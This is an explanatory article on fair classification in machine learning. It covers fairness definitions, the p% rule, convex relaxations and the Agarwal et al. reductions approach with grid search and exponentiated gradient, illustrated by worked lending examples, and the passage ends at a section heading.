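# The reductions approach to fair classification, and convex relaxations of fairness constraints

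## Fair classification as an optimisation problem with constraints

Researchers in fair classification, a branch of machine learning, train programs to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and try to keep those decisions from falling much more heavily on one group than on another. A common way to do this is to treat fairness as a constraint and find the most accurate decision rule among those whose approval rates for, say, women and men differ by no more than a set amount. This problem is hard to solve mainly because accuracy and approval rates are calculated by counting decisions, so they change in jumps as the rule is adjusted. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) replaces the fairness constraint with an easier one. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the constraint and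 widens the range of permitted solutions.

### The setting

Each training example is a person, described by a triple (X, A, Y). X holds the features: for a loan applicant, perhaps income, payment history and the amount requested. A is the protected attribute, meaning the group membership, such as sex or race, across which one compares outcomes. Y is the label, the thing to predict, and takes the value 1 or 0; here 1 will mean that the person repays. A classifier h takes in X and returns a decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Many classifiers get there by way of a score f(x), a real number, with h(x) = 1 when f(x) is positive. The set of points where the score is zero is the decision boundary. The error of a classifier is the probability that its decision differs from the label:

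err(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Ordinary training picks a classifier with low error from some family, such as linear rules, decision trees or neural networks. The field's standard benchmark is the Adult income data, which contains records of about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is usually sex or race.

A classifier with low error can still treat people unequally, because the labels it learns from may reflect the habits of the people who produced them. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an automated screening system at St George's, a London medical school, that learned from earlier decisions by human screeners. Those screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers made more often. The system came to associate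 race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and continued to do so after the applicants' English had improved.

Deleting A from the data does not solve this. A postcode often correlates with race, so a classifier that never receives race can still produce very different results by race. Zafar and colleagues explain that US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where the decision uses the protected attribute, from disparate impact, where the outcomes fall disproportionately on one group whatever the inputs were. An attribute-blind classifier, one that does not use A when it makes decisions, avoids disparate treatment but may still have disparate impact. Both methods can produce attribute-blind classifiers because they need A only during training, to measure and limit the difference in outcomes.

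### Three definitions of fairness

This invented example illustrates all three. A lender has 200 applicants in two groups of 100, and two candidate classifiers, h₁ and h₂.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| h₁ approves: repayers, defaulters | 48, 8 | 32, 12 |
| h₂ approves: repayers, defaulters | 48, 8 | 32, 24 |

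The share of a group that receives the positive decision is its selection rate. Demographic parity holds when the selection rate is the same in every group, and so equal to the overall rate:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] for every group a

Under h₁ the selection rates are 56% and 44%, a disparity of 12 percentage points, so demographic parity fails. Under h₂ both rates are 56%, so it holds. But h₂ achieves this by approving twelve more people in group 1, all of whom will default, which raises the error from 20% to 26%.

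Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, compares like with like. The selection rates must match across groups among people with the same true label:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y] for every a and for y = 0 and 1

The results are reversed for equalized odds. The classifier h₁ satisfies it exactly, since it approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group. But h₂ violates it by approving 20% of the defaulters in group 0 and 40% in group 1.

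Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of this that concerns people whose true label is positive:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = 1] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = 1] for every a

Both classifiers satisfy it, since each approves 80% of repayers in either group. What happens to defaulters is irrelevant to this definition.

The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds depends a good deal on how far one trusts the label Y. Agarwal and colleagues repeat two known objections to demographic parity. It permits a classifier that is accurate for one group and guesses at random for the other, provided the overall rates agree. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the label correlates with the group. In the example, a perfect classifier would approve 60 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1. Equalized odds has neither flaw, but it compares predictions with the labels, so if the labels reflect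 past prejudice, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds and still reproduce that prejudice. Similarly, Zafar and colleagues think proportional outcomes may help correct for biased historical decisions, but may mislead where one can tell whether past decisions were right.

### The four-fifths guideline and the p% rule

US employment practice uses a looser version of demographic parity, described by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), in guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the lending example, h₁ satisfies equalized odds perfectly but would fall just short of this threshold, because its selection rates are 44% and 56%, a ratio of about 79%.

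Computer scientists sometimes quote the guideline as a flat requirement, and Agarwal and colleagues do so. The regulation is softer. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Zafar and colleagues turn the guideline into a formula and let the threshold vary, which gives the p% rule. Writing r₀ and r₁ for the two groups' selection rates:

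min(r₀ / r₁, r₁ / r₀) ≥ p / 100

Setting p = 80 gives the four-fifths guideline and p = 100 gives demographic parity. Below p = 100, the ratio of two rates and the difference between them can lead to different conclusions about fairness. At p = 80, rates of 90% and 72% pass despite differing by 18 percentage points, while rates of 4% and 2% differ by only 2 points but fail because their ratio is 50%.

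The guideline's official standing has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since issued a rule removing references to them from its regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, but National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the statute's disparate-impact provisions remain in force. These changes don't affect the mathematics, because the user chooses the value of p.

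### Why the constraint is hard

With demographic parity as the chosen definition, the training problem is this:

minimise err(h) subject to |P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] − P[h(X) = 1]| ≤ c for every group a

The number c is the slack, the amount of deviation one is willing to tolerate; c = 0 demands exact parity. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice one computes them as fractions of the training data. The selection rate of group a, with nₐ members, becomes

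(1 / nₐ) × Σ 1{f(Xᵢ) > 0}, summing over the people i in group a

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The trouble is all in that indicator.

As an example, suppose four people each have a single feature x. The two in group 0 have x = 6 and x = 7, and the two in group 1 have x = 2 and x = 3. The score is f(x) = x − t, so only the threshold t has to be learned.

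| Threshold t | Selection rate, group 0 | Selection rate, group 1 | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| between 2 and 3 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| between 3 and 6 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| between 6 and 7 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| above 7 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Moving t from 4 to 5 changes nothing, because nobody crosses the boundary. Moving it from 5.9 to 6.1 abruptly halves group 0's rate. Most training algorithms work by finding small changes in the parameters that improve the result. On a flat stretch, no small change has any effect, and at a jump there is no sensible way to determine which small change would help. Zafar and colleagues cite this flatness as an obstacle to using the p% rule directly, in addition to the more basic obstacle that the rule is not convex.

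A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl-shaped curve. If an algorithm keeps lowering a convex function until no small change in the parameters lowers it further, it has found the function's lowest value. The set of parameters that the constraints permit is convex if every point on the line between any two permitted settings is also permitted. Standard software can reliably minimise a convex function over a convex set, even with very many parameters.

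The four-person example violates the condition about as badly as possible. Thresholds of 1 and 9 both satisfy demographic parity exactly, because everyone gets a yes at 1 and no one does at 9. At the midpoint, t = 5, everyone in group 0 gets a yes and no one in group 1 does. With thousands of people and dozens of parameters, the permitted region can consist of scattered pieces, and an algorithm that starts in one piece cannot determine whether another contains a better solution.

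### What training does about error, and why fairness is different

Classification error is also a sum of indicators, one for each mistake, and has the same steps and plateaus. Machine learning dealt with that long ago by training on a surrogate, a smooth or convex function that stands in for the count. Let m be the score with its sign arranged so that positive means correct: m = f(x) when Y = 1 and m = −f(x) when Y = 0. The two usual surrogates are

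hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

logistic loss: log(1 + e^(−m))

Support vector machines use hinge loss, and logistic regression uses logistic loss. Suppose an applicant who would repay gets a score of −2. This counts as one mistake, with a hinge loss of 3 and a logistic loss of about 2.13. If the score rises to −0.5, it still counts as one mistake, but the losses fall to 1.5 and about 0.97, so the algorithm has a slope to follow before the decision changes. Both losses are convex in m, and also in the parameters if the score is linear in them. Hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so the total hinge loss is an upper bound on the number of mistakes, and minimising it lowers that bound.

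Replacing each indicator with a hinge-shaped curve does not work directly for the fairness constraint, as it does for the error. The error is a sum of mistakes, all with a plus sign, so it becomes a sum of convex curves, which is convex. A disparity is one rate minus another, and the minus sign makes the second rate's curve concave. The sum of a convex curve and a concave one is, in general, neither convex nor concave. The replacement also stops giving an upper bound, because overestimating both rates does not bound the difference between them. Only a straight line stays convex with either sign in front of it.

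### Two ways out

One way to handle a non-convex fairness constraint is to replace it with a convex relaxation, a convex constraint that is supposed to track it. Zafar and colleagues use the decision boundary covariance, which is the covariance between the protected attribute and the classifier's raw score rather than its yes-or-no decision. For linear classifiers, the whole problem is then convex and takes hardly more work than ordinary training. However, the constraint now limits the covariance instead of the disparity itself. Agarwal and colleagues put methods of this type in a group whose fairness guarantees, they say, typically hold only under strong assumptions about the distribution of the data.

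The alternative is to keep the constraint unchanged and enlarge the set of classifiers to include randomised ones. A randomised classifier is a probability distribution over classifiers, one of which is drawn for each decision. In the four-person example, it could toss a coin for each applicant and apply the threshold of 1 on heads and 9 on tails. Everyone then has a 50% chance of being selected, so the disparity in expected selection rates is zero. This is useless as a lending policy because it ignores x, but it shows that averaging the two classifiers' decisions preserves parity, even though averaging their thresholds gave the worst possible disparity. The error and selection rates of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its members, so the problem is linear in the weights.

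The reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues takes this second way. It constrains the selection rates themselves instead of using a relaxed constraint such as one on covariance. It uses a convex surrogate only in the learning step, when an ordinary training algorithm fits each member of the mixture.

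## Turning fairness constraints into weights on training examples

In computer science, a reduction solves a new problem by translating it into one that existing software can solve. Agarwal and colleagues translate fair classification into weighted classification, which is ordinary training except that some mistakes count for more than others. They write the fairness constraints as linear inequalities and set a penalty for violating each one. From these, they calculate a penalty for predicting yes for each person in the training data. A standard algorithm then trains on the data with those individual penalties attached, without needing any information about groups or fairness.

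### Constraints as averages

Demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity all compare averages of decisions over different sets of people. Agarwal and colleagues write every such average in one form, a conditional moment:

μⱼ(h) = E[gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) | event j]

Here E[…] means the average, gⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated for each person, and event j is a condition that picks out the people to average over. For the selection rate of group a, written μₐ, g is the decision h(X) and the event is A = a. For the overall selection rate, written μₐₗₗ, g is again h(X) and the event includes everyone. With the moments collected in a list μ(h), the fairness requirement becomes

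Mμ(h) ≤ c

Each row of the matrix M holds the coefficients of one constraint, and the matching entry of c is its slack.

Demographic parity with two groups needs four rows, because each group needs one row to limit how far its rate can be above the overall rate and another to limit how far it can be below. The last column of this table applies them to the lending classifier h₁, which approves 56% of group 0, 44% of group 1 and 50% of all applicants.

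| Constraint | μ₀ | μ₁ | μₐₗₗ | Value under h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 not too high | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.06 |
| Group 0 not too low | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.06 |
| Group 1 not too high | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.06 |
| Group 1 not too low | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.06 |

h₁ breaks two of the four constraints when the slack in every row is 0.05, but satisfies them all when the slack is 0.06, even though the two groups' rates differ by 0.12. The slack limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice as large as the slack. *Mitigation*, a chapter in the user guide for Fairlearn, the open-source library that implements the method, warns users about this.

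Other definitions need only different events or a different g. For equalized odds, the events are the combinations of group and true label, such as A = 0 and Y = 1, and M compares each combination with everyone who has the same label. With two groups, M has eight rows. Equality of opportunity keeps only the four rows for Y = 1. To equalise error rates, one sets g to 1 for wrong decisions and 0 for right ones. One can also require parity within each income band by adding the band to the event, though Fairlearn advises caution because income may reflect historical bias.

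The p% rule can be written as a linear constraint, although it involves a ratio. Requiring μ₀ / μ₁ to be at least 0.8 is the same as requiring 0.8μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ 0. Fairlearn offers such ratio constraints, but compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Users can also impose several definitions of fairness at once by stacking their rows, but if the definitions contradict each other, the method's guarantees become vacuous.

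The form has one real restriction, which is that the event must not depend on h. This excludes predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group:

P[Y = 1 | h(X) = 1, A = a] is the same for every group a

The condition after the bar includes h(X) = 1, so changing the classifier changes the set of people to average over. Calibration fails for the same reason. It requires that, among people with the same score, the share with a positive label be the same in every group, and the classifier determines who has the same score.

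### Why mixtures make the problem linear

Write Q(h) for the probability that a randomised classifier Q draws the classifier h. The error and the moments of Q are then weighted averages:

err(Q) = Σ Q(h) err(h)

μⱼ(Q) = Σ Q(h) μⱼ(h)

This works because the classifier is drawn independently of the person, and the event does not depend on which classifier is drawn, so one can average over people first and then over classifiers.

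Suppose one classifier has an error of 0.10 and a disparity of +0.20, meaning that it selects group 0 at a rate 20 percentage points higher than group 1. Another has an error of 0.16 and a disparity of −0.10, so it favours group 1. Neither satisfies demographic parity. Now use the more accurate one for a random third of decisions and the other for the remaining two-thirds:

disparity = 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × (−0.10) = 0

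error = 1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.16 = 0.14

If the lender tolerates a disparity of 0.05, an even split is enough, and the error falls to 0.13.

Predictive parity compares the share of approved people who repay, and mixing classifiers does not simply average their shares. Suppose one classifier approves 10 people in a group, all of whom repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. The shares are 100% and 50%, which average to 75%. But an even mixture of the two classifiers approves 50 people on average, of whom 27.5 repay, so its share is 55%.

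Mixing also determines the shape of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If two classifiers are each the most accurate possible at their own level of disparity, mixtures of them achieve every combination of error and disparity on the straight line between them, so the lowest possible error at an intermediate disparity can't lie above that line. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted disparity for any measure that is linear in this sense. In practice, removing the last few points of disparity usually raises error the most.

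The training problem is now to minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c. As before, fractions of the training data replace the true probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues loosen the constraints slightly to allow for sampling error. The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities Q(h), so standard software could solve the problem easily if the family of classifiers were small. But each classifier adds an unknown, and a family of decision trees or neural networks has far too many members to list, so the reduction solves the problem without listing them.

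### Putting a price on each violation

The usual way to handle a constraint in optimisation is to convert it into a penalty. Each constraint k gets a multiplier λₖ, a number that is zero or positive and acts as the price of violating that constraint. Adding the penalties to the error gives the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λₖ × (row k of Mμ(Q) − cₖ)

If λₖ is 0.5 and the mixture exceeds the slack of constraint k by 0.04, the penalty is 0.02, equivalent to two extra percentage points of error. An algorithm can find suitable multipliers by treating the problem as a two-player game, but the rest of the derivation takes them as given.

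For fixed multipliers, L is linear in the probabilities Q(h), so its value for a mixture is a weighted average of its values for the individual classifiers. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so some single classifier always does at least as well as any mixture, and the task is to find it.

For demographic parity, each group has one multiplier for being too high and another for being too low. Only the difference between them affects the choice of classifier, so one can subtract the second from the first and work with a single multiplier λₐ per group, which may be negative. The slack adds the same constant for every classifier, so it drops out. What remains to minimise is

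err(h) + Σ λₐ × (μₐ(h) − μₐₗₗ(h)), summing over the groups

Now consider what one more approval does to this expression. Let n be the number of people in the training data and pₐ the share of them in group a, so that the group has npₐ members. Approving one more of them raises the group's selection rate by 1/(npₐ) and the overall rate by 1/n. The overall rate appears once for every group, each time multiplied by that group's λ. The total penalty therefore rises by

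(1/n) × (λₐ / pₐ − Σλ)

where Σλ is the sum of all the groups' multipliers. A mistake adds 1/n to the error. After multiplying everything by n, each person in group a has two costs:

cost of a no: 1 if Y = 1, and 0 if Y = 0

cost of a yes: 0 if Y = 1, and 1 if Y = 0, plus λₐ / pₐ − Σλ

The extra term in the cost of a yes, the adjustment δₐ, is the same for everyone in a group. Dividing by pₐ makes it larger for smaller groups, because one decision changes a small group's rate more.

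Minimising the sum of these costs is cost-sensitive classification, in which each example has its own cost for each possible prediction. The same reasoning works for any constraints of the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. In general, the extra cost of giving person i the decision v, which is 0 or 1, is

Σ Mₖⱼ × λₖ × gⱼ(Xᵢ, Aᵢ, Yᵢ, v) / pⱼ

summing over every constraint k and every moment j whose event includes person i, where pⱼ is the share of the training data that the event covers.

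For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the true label as well as the group. The lending classifier h₂ treats repayers in both groups equally but approves 40% of defaulters in group 1 and only 20% in group 0. One could correct this with multipliers of +0.06 on group 1's defaulters, who make up 30% of the data, and −0.06 on group 0's defaulters, who make up 20%. The multipliers sum to zero, so the cost of approving a defaulter rises by 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2 in group 1 and falls by 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3 in group 0. The costs for repayers do not change.

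### From costs to labels and weights

Few standard algorithms accept two costs per example, but many accept a label and a weight. The costs can be converted by setting the label to the decision with the lower cost and the weight to the difference between the two costs. A classifier incurs at least the lower cost on every example, and adds the difference only when its decision doesn't match the label. Minimising the total cost is therefore the same as minimising the total weight of the examples it misclassifies relative to these labels.

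Suppose 60% of a population is in group 0 and 40% is in group 1, and group 0's selection rate is too high. If λ₀ = +0.12 and λ₁ = −0.12, the multipliers sum to zero, so the adjustments are 0.12 / 0.6 = +0.2 for group 0 and −0.12 / 0.4 = −0.3 for group 1.

| Person | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repays | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group 0, defaults | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
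| Group 1, repays | 1 | −0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Group 1, defaults | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

All four labels are still the true ones. In group 0, refusing a repayer now counts for less than a full mistake and approving a defaulter counts for more, which pushes the classifier towards refusals. In group 1, the weights push it towards approvals. Training uses the protected attribute only to set these weights, so the classifier can still make predictions without it.

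Because the reduction changes only the labels and the weights, it works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. The derivation assumes that the algorithm finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, but real algorithms only approximate this classifier.

### What the weights do to decisions

A classifier that knew each person's true probability of repaying, P[Y = 1 | X, A], would minimise expected cost by approving anyone for whom a yes is cheaper on average. Writing q for that probability, a no costs q on average and a yes costs 1 − q + δₐ. So the classifier approves when

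q > 1/2 + δₐ / 2

Without fairness constraints, the threshold is 50% for everyone. In the example, the constraint raises it to 60% for group 0 and lowers it to 35% for group 1. Zeng and colleagues derive the same rule another way, from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. They prove that for demographic parity, a rule with group-specific thresholds of this form has the lowest error of any classifier with the same limit on disparity. The proof assumes that no sizeable set of people falls exactly on a threshold. If one does, the best classifier may have to randomise among them.

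An attribute-blind classifier can't use a separate threshold for each group. Zeng and colleagues show that its best threshold depends on how likely a person is to belong to each group, given their features. In the example, suppose 80% of people with some set of features belong to group 1. Their average adjustment is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = −0.2, so their threshold is 40%. If 90% of people with another set of features belong to group 0, their threshold is 57.5%. The best attribute-blind classifier therefore treats people differently according to features that correlate with group. People whose features are typical of group 1 benefit from the lower threshold even if they belong to group 0, while members of group 1 with features typical of group 0 face the higher one.

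The same correction works with more than two possible decisions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate multiplier for each combination of label and group. For demographic parity, its attribute-blind classifier takes the probability of each label, subtracts that label's average adjustment given the person's features, and chooses the label with the highest result. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) also extends the reduction to several labels, and its convergence proof again relies on error and constraints being linear in the randomised classifier.

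If an algorithm doesn't accept weights, one can change the data instead. Zeng and colleagues multiply the share of repayers in each group by one minus the group's threshold, and the share of defaulters by the threshold, then resample the data to match. With thresholds of 60% for group 0 and 35% for group 1, the factors for repayers and defaulters are 0.4 and 0.6 in group 0, and 0.65 and 0.35 in group 1. These are half the weights in the table.

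### When the labels flip

If the multipliers are four times larger, at +0.48 and −0.48, the adjustments become +0.8 for group 0 and −1.2 for group 1. For a defaulter in group 1, predicting no still has a cost of 0, but predicting yes has a cost of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Yes now has the lower cost, so this person enters the training data with the label 1 and a weight of 0.2.

The new label means only that, at the current multiplier, approving this applicant adds 1 to the objective through the error and subtracts 1.2 through the fairness penalty. It doesn't mean that the applicant would repay. The true label Y is unchanged, and approving the applicant still counts toward the classifier's error. Everyone in group 1 now has a positive label, but repayers have a weight of 2.2 and defaulters only 0.2.

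If the classifier can use A, a flipped label is a sign that the multiplier is probably too large. The threshold for group 1 would be 1/2 − 0.6, or −10%, so a classifier with accurate probabilities would approve the whole group. An attribute-blind classifier must give the same decision to everyone with the same features, including members of group 0, whose defaulters now carry a weight of 1.8, so the flipped labels may still lead to a sensible compromise.

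With two groups and opposite multipliers, a group's labels start to flip when the size of its multiplier exceeds its share of the population. In the example, this happens above 0.4 for group 1 and would happen above 0.6 for group 0, whose positive labels would turn negative. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, a multiplier just over 0.05 is enough.

Before the reduction, Kamiran and Calders had proposed a method in 2012 that changes labels to improve fairness. It trains an ordinary classifier and relabels the examples closest to the decision boundary, where a change reduces accuracy least. Under demographic parity, the reduction instead makes the same adjustment for everyone in a group, so it flips either all of the group's negative labels or none of them. The training algorithm then determines which people are approved.

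### Searching over the multipliers

Grid search is the simplest way to choose the multipliers. It trains a classifier for each candidate value in a list, measures each classifier's error and disparity on the original labels, and keeps the classifier with the best balance between the two.

For two groups under demographic parity, the candidates lie along a single line. There are formally two multipliers, but different pairs can produce the same weights. For example, multipliers of +0.30 and 0 give adjustments of 0.30 / 0.6 − 0.30 = +0.2 and 0 − 0.30 = −0.3, just as +0.12 and −0.12 did. The adjustments always satisfy

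p₀δ₀ + p₁δ₁ = 0

so choosing δ₀ fixes δ₁.

Suppose 1,000 applicants fall into four bands by their chance of repaying, and a classifier that is allowed to use A learns these chances exactly.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 0 | Applicants in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 240 | 80 |
| 55% | 120 | 80 |
| 40% | 120 | 120 |
| 10% | 120 | 120 |

Setting λ₀ = λ and λ₁ = −λ, four training runs would produce these results:

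| λ | Thresholds, groups 0 and 1 | Selection rates, groups 0 and 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 22.6% |
| 0.07 | 55.8%, 41.3% | 40%, 40% | 23.8% |
| 0.12 | 60%, 35% | 40%, 70% | 26.2% |
| 0.48 | 90%, −10% | 40%, 100% | 35.8% |

The run at λ = 0.07 achieves exact parity and raises the error by 1.2 percentage points. Any λ between 0.06 and 0.08 gives the same classifier, but a grid with steps of 0.12 would miss that range and jump from a disparity of 20 points in favour of group 0 to one of 30 points in favour of group 1. A mixture could still reach parity, with an error of about 24.0%, by using the classifier from λ = 0 for 60% of decisions and the one from λ = 0.12 for the other 40%. Grid search can't produce this mixture because it returns a single classifier.

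Returning a single classifier can also be an advantage, since a lender may not want to give identical applications different answers. Agarwal and colleagues recommend grid search for such cases, even though it may lose some accuracy or modestly violate the constraints. In their experiments with two groups, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but on new data it performed very similarly to the version that finds the multipliers automatically.

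Fairlearn's *grid_search.py* implements the method in little code. For each set of multipliers, the program takes each person's penalty for predicting 0 and subtracts the penalty for predicting 1. It sets the person's label to 1 if the difference is positive and to 0 otherwise, and uses the absolute difference as the weight. It then trains a fresh copy of the user's algorithm on these labels and weights. If all the labels are the same, it skips training and uses a classifier that always predicts that label. By default, it tries ten sets of multipliers, with values between −2 and 2, and picks the classifier with the lowest sum of error and worst constraint violation, weighted equally. Users can change the weighting or supply their own grid.

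The number of training runs in a grid search rises steeply with the number of groups. Under demographic parity, the grid has one dimension fewer than there are groups. Equalized odds doubles the number of dimensions because each true label has its own adjustments. Agarwal and colleagues ran one experiment on the Adult data with four groups, formed by combining sex with race, which gives three dimensions under demographic parity and six under equalized odds. With ten values per dimension, a grid search would take 1,000 training runs for demographic parity and a million for equalized odds. They ruled it out in both cases because it required too much computation.

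### Predicting numbers instead of decisions

Many institutions want a number, such as a predicted grade or a risk of default, and leave the decision to a person. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extend the reduction to this setting. Their version of demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Equivalently, the share of people whose prediction is at least z must be the same in every group for every z, so any cut-off a decision-maker later applies will also satisfy demographic parity.

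There are infinitely many values of z, so the method uses an evenly spaced grid of them. At each grid value, whether the prediction reaches z is a yes-or-no decision, with a penalty that depends on how much the loss changes when the prediction crosses z. The fairness adjustment has the same form as before, with a separate multiplier for each group and each z. The experiments used a grid of 40 values, which turns 1,000 people into 40,000 weighted examples. To avoid this growth, the paper also describes a much faster heuristic that gives each person one new target and fits an ordinary regression to those targets.

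A different constraint, bounded group loss, limits the average loss in each group to a chosen maximum. Because the constraint and the objective use the same loss, the reduction gives each person in group a a weight of 1 + λₐ / pₐ, with no yes-or-no decisions or relabelling. This constraint may be impossible to satisfy, unlike demographic parity, which is always satisfied by a predictor that gives everyone the same number. If the features contain too little information about a group, no predictor may be accurate enough to meet the limit on that group's loss. The algorithm then reports that the problem is infeasible, and the remedy is to collect more data or better features for that group.

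## The two-player game that sets the weights

Grid search tries multipliers from a list, which takes too long with more than a few groups. The main algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues adjusts the multipliers as it goes. It trains a classifier, checks which groups the classifier selects too often or too rarely, raises the multipliers on those violations, and trains again. After enough rounds, an equal mixture of all the trained classifiers comes close to the most accurate mixture that satisfies the constraints. The proof treats the procedure as a game.

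### The rules of the game

The two players are parts of the same program. The Q-player chooses a mixture of classifiers Q to minimize the Lagrangian L(Q, λ), which is the error plus the penalties. The λ-player chooses the multipliers λ to maximize it. The multipliers can sum to at most B, a cap the user sets.

A best response is a player's best move when the other player's move is fixed. The λ-player's best response is simple. If Q satisfies all the constraints, it sets every multiplier to zero. Otherwise it puts the whole of B on the constraint that Q violates most. Against such an opponent, the Q-player pays

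err(Q) + B × (largest violation)

so the cap is the highest price that the game can put on unfairness. The Q-player's best response to fixed multipliers is a single classifier, which it finds with one run of cost-sensitive training.

A saddle point is a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. One always exists here because L is linear in each player's move and mixtures of permitted moves are also permitted. Without randomised classifiers, a saddle point might not exist.

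The two classifiers used earlier to illustrate mixtures make a small enough game to solve by hand. Classifier U has an error of 0.10 and a disparity of +0.20, and classifier V has an error of 0.16 and a disparity of −0.10. Suppose that these are the only classifiers in the family and that the slack is zero. One multiplier, λ₊, penalises positive disparity and another, λ₋, penalises negative disparity. Only their difference λ = λ₊ − λ₋ affects the result, so the costs are

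L(U, λ) = 0.10 + 0.20λ

L(V, λ) = 0.16 − 0.10λ

These are equal at λ = 0.2, where both come to 0.14. Below 0.2 the Q-player prefers U, and above 0.2 it prefers V. The saddle point combines λ = 0.2 with a mixture of one-third U and two-thirds V. Neither player can gain by changing its choice there, because both classifiers give the Q-player the same value and the mixture has no disparity for the λ-player to penalise.

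The cap B has to be high enough for this to work. If B were 0.1, the error plus penalty would never be more than 0.12 for U or less than 0.15 for V, so the Q-player would choose U every time despite the penalty.

### Algorithm 1

The players may not reach the saddle point if they take turns making their best responses. In the example with B = 1, the Q-player starts with U, the λ-player answers with λ = 1, the Q-player switches to V, the λ-player answers with λ = −1, and the Q-player goes back to U. The two classifiers alternate forever, and their average still has a disparity of 0.05.

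The λ-player therefore has to move more gradually. Agarwal and colleagues use a method called exponentiated gradient, which keeps a running total θₖ for each constraint and sets the multipliers to

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ))

where the sum runs over all the constraints. A constraint that one classifier after another violates builds up a large total and takes a growing share of B. The 1 in the denominator leaves part of B unspent. If the classifiers satisfy all the constraints with room to spare, every total falls and the multipliers shrink towards zero.

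All the totals start at zero, and each round has five steps:

1. Calculate the multipliers from the totals.
2. Train the classifier that is the best response to those multipliers.
3. Form Q̂, an equal mixture of all the classifiers trained so far, and λ̂, the average of all the multipliers used so far.
4. Calculate the gap, which is the most that either player could gain by deviating from Q̂ and λ̂. If it is no larger than a chosen tolerance ν, stop and return Q̂.
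5. Otherwise, add η times the classifier's violation of each constraint to that constraint's total, and start the next round. The number η is the learning rate.

In round 1 of the example with B = 1 and η = 2, both totals are zero, so λ₊ and λ₋ are each 1/3 and cancel out, giving λ = 0. The best response is U, the more accurate classifier. The gap is 0.20, because the λ-player could raise L from 0.10 to 0.30 by switching to λ = 1. U's disparity of +0.20 then moves the totals to +0.4 and −0.4.

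In round 2, exp(0.4) is 1.49 and exp(−0.4) is 0.67, so the denominator is 3.16. Then λ₊ is 0.47 and λ₋ is 0.21, and their difference, λ, is 0.26. This is above 0.2, so the Q-player's best response is V. The mixture is now half U and half V, with a disparity of +0.05. V's disparity of −0.10 brings the totals back to +0.2 and −0.2, so λ is 0.13 in round 3 and the Q-player returns to U.

| Round | λ | Classifier trained | Error of mixture | Disparity of mixture | Gap |
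|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | U | 0.100 | +0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.26 | V | 0.130 | +0.050 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.13 | U | 0.120 | +0.100 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.38 | V | 0.130 | +0.050 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.26 | V | 0.136 | +0.020 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.26 | V | 0.1375 | +0.0125 | 0.0097 |

From round 3 onwards, the sequence U, V, V repeats, so the mixture approaches one-third U and two-thirds V. Only the averages converge. The multiplier keeps moving between 0.13 and 0.38 from round to round, and none of the classifiers is fair on its own.

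Even the averages don't reach the saddle point exactly. The multiplier averages about 0.26 in the long run instead of 0.2, so the gap levels off near 0.006. A lower learning rate would reduce this gap, but the algorithm would take longer to converge.

### Why average play converges

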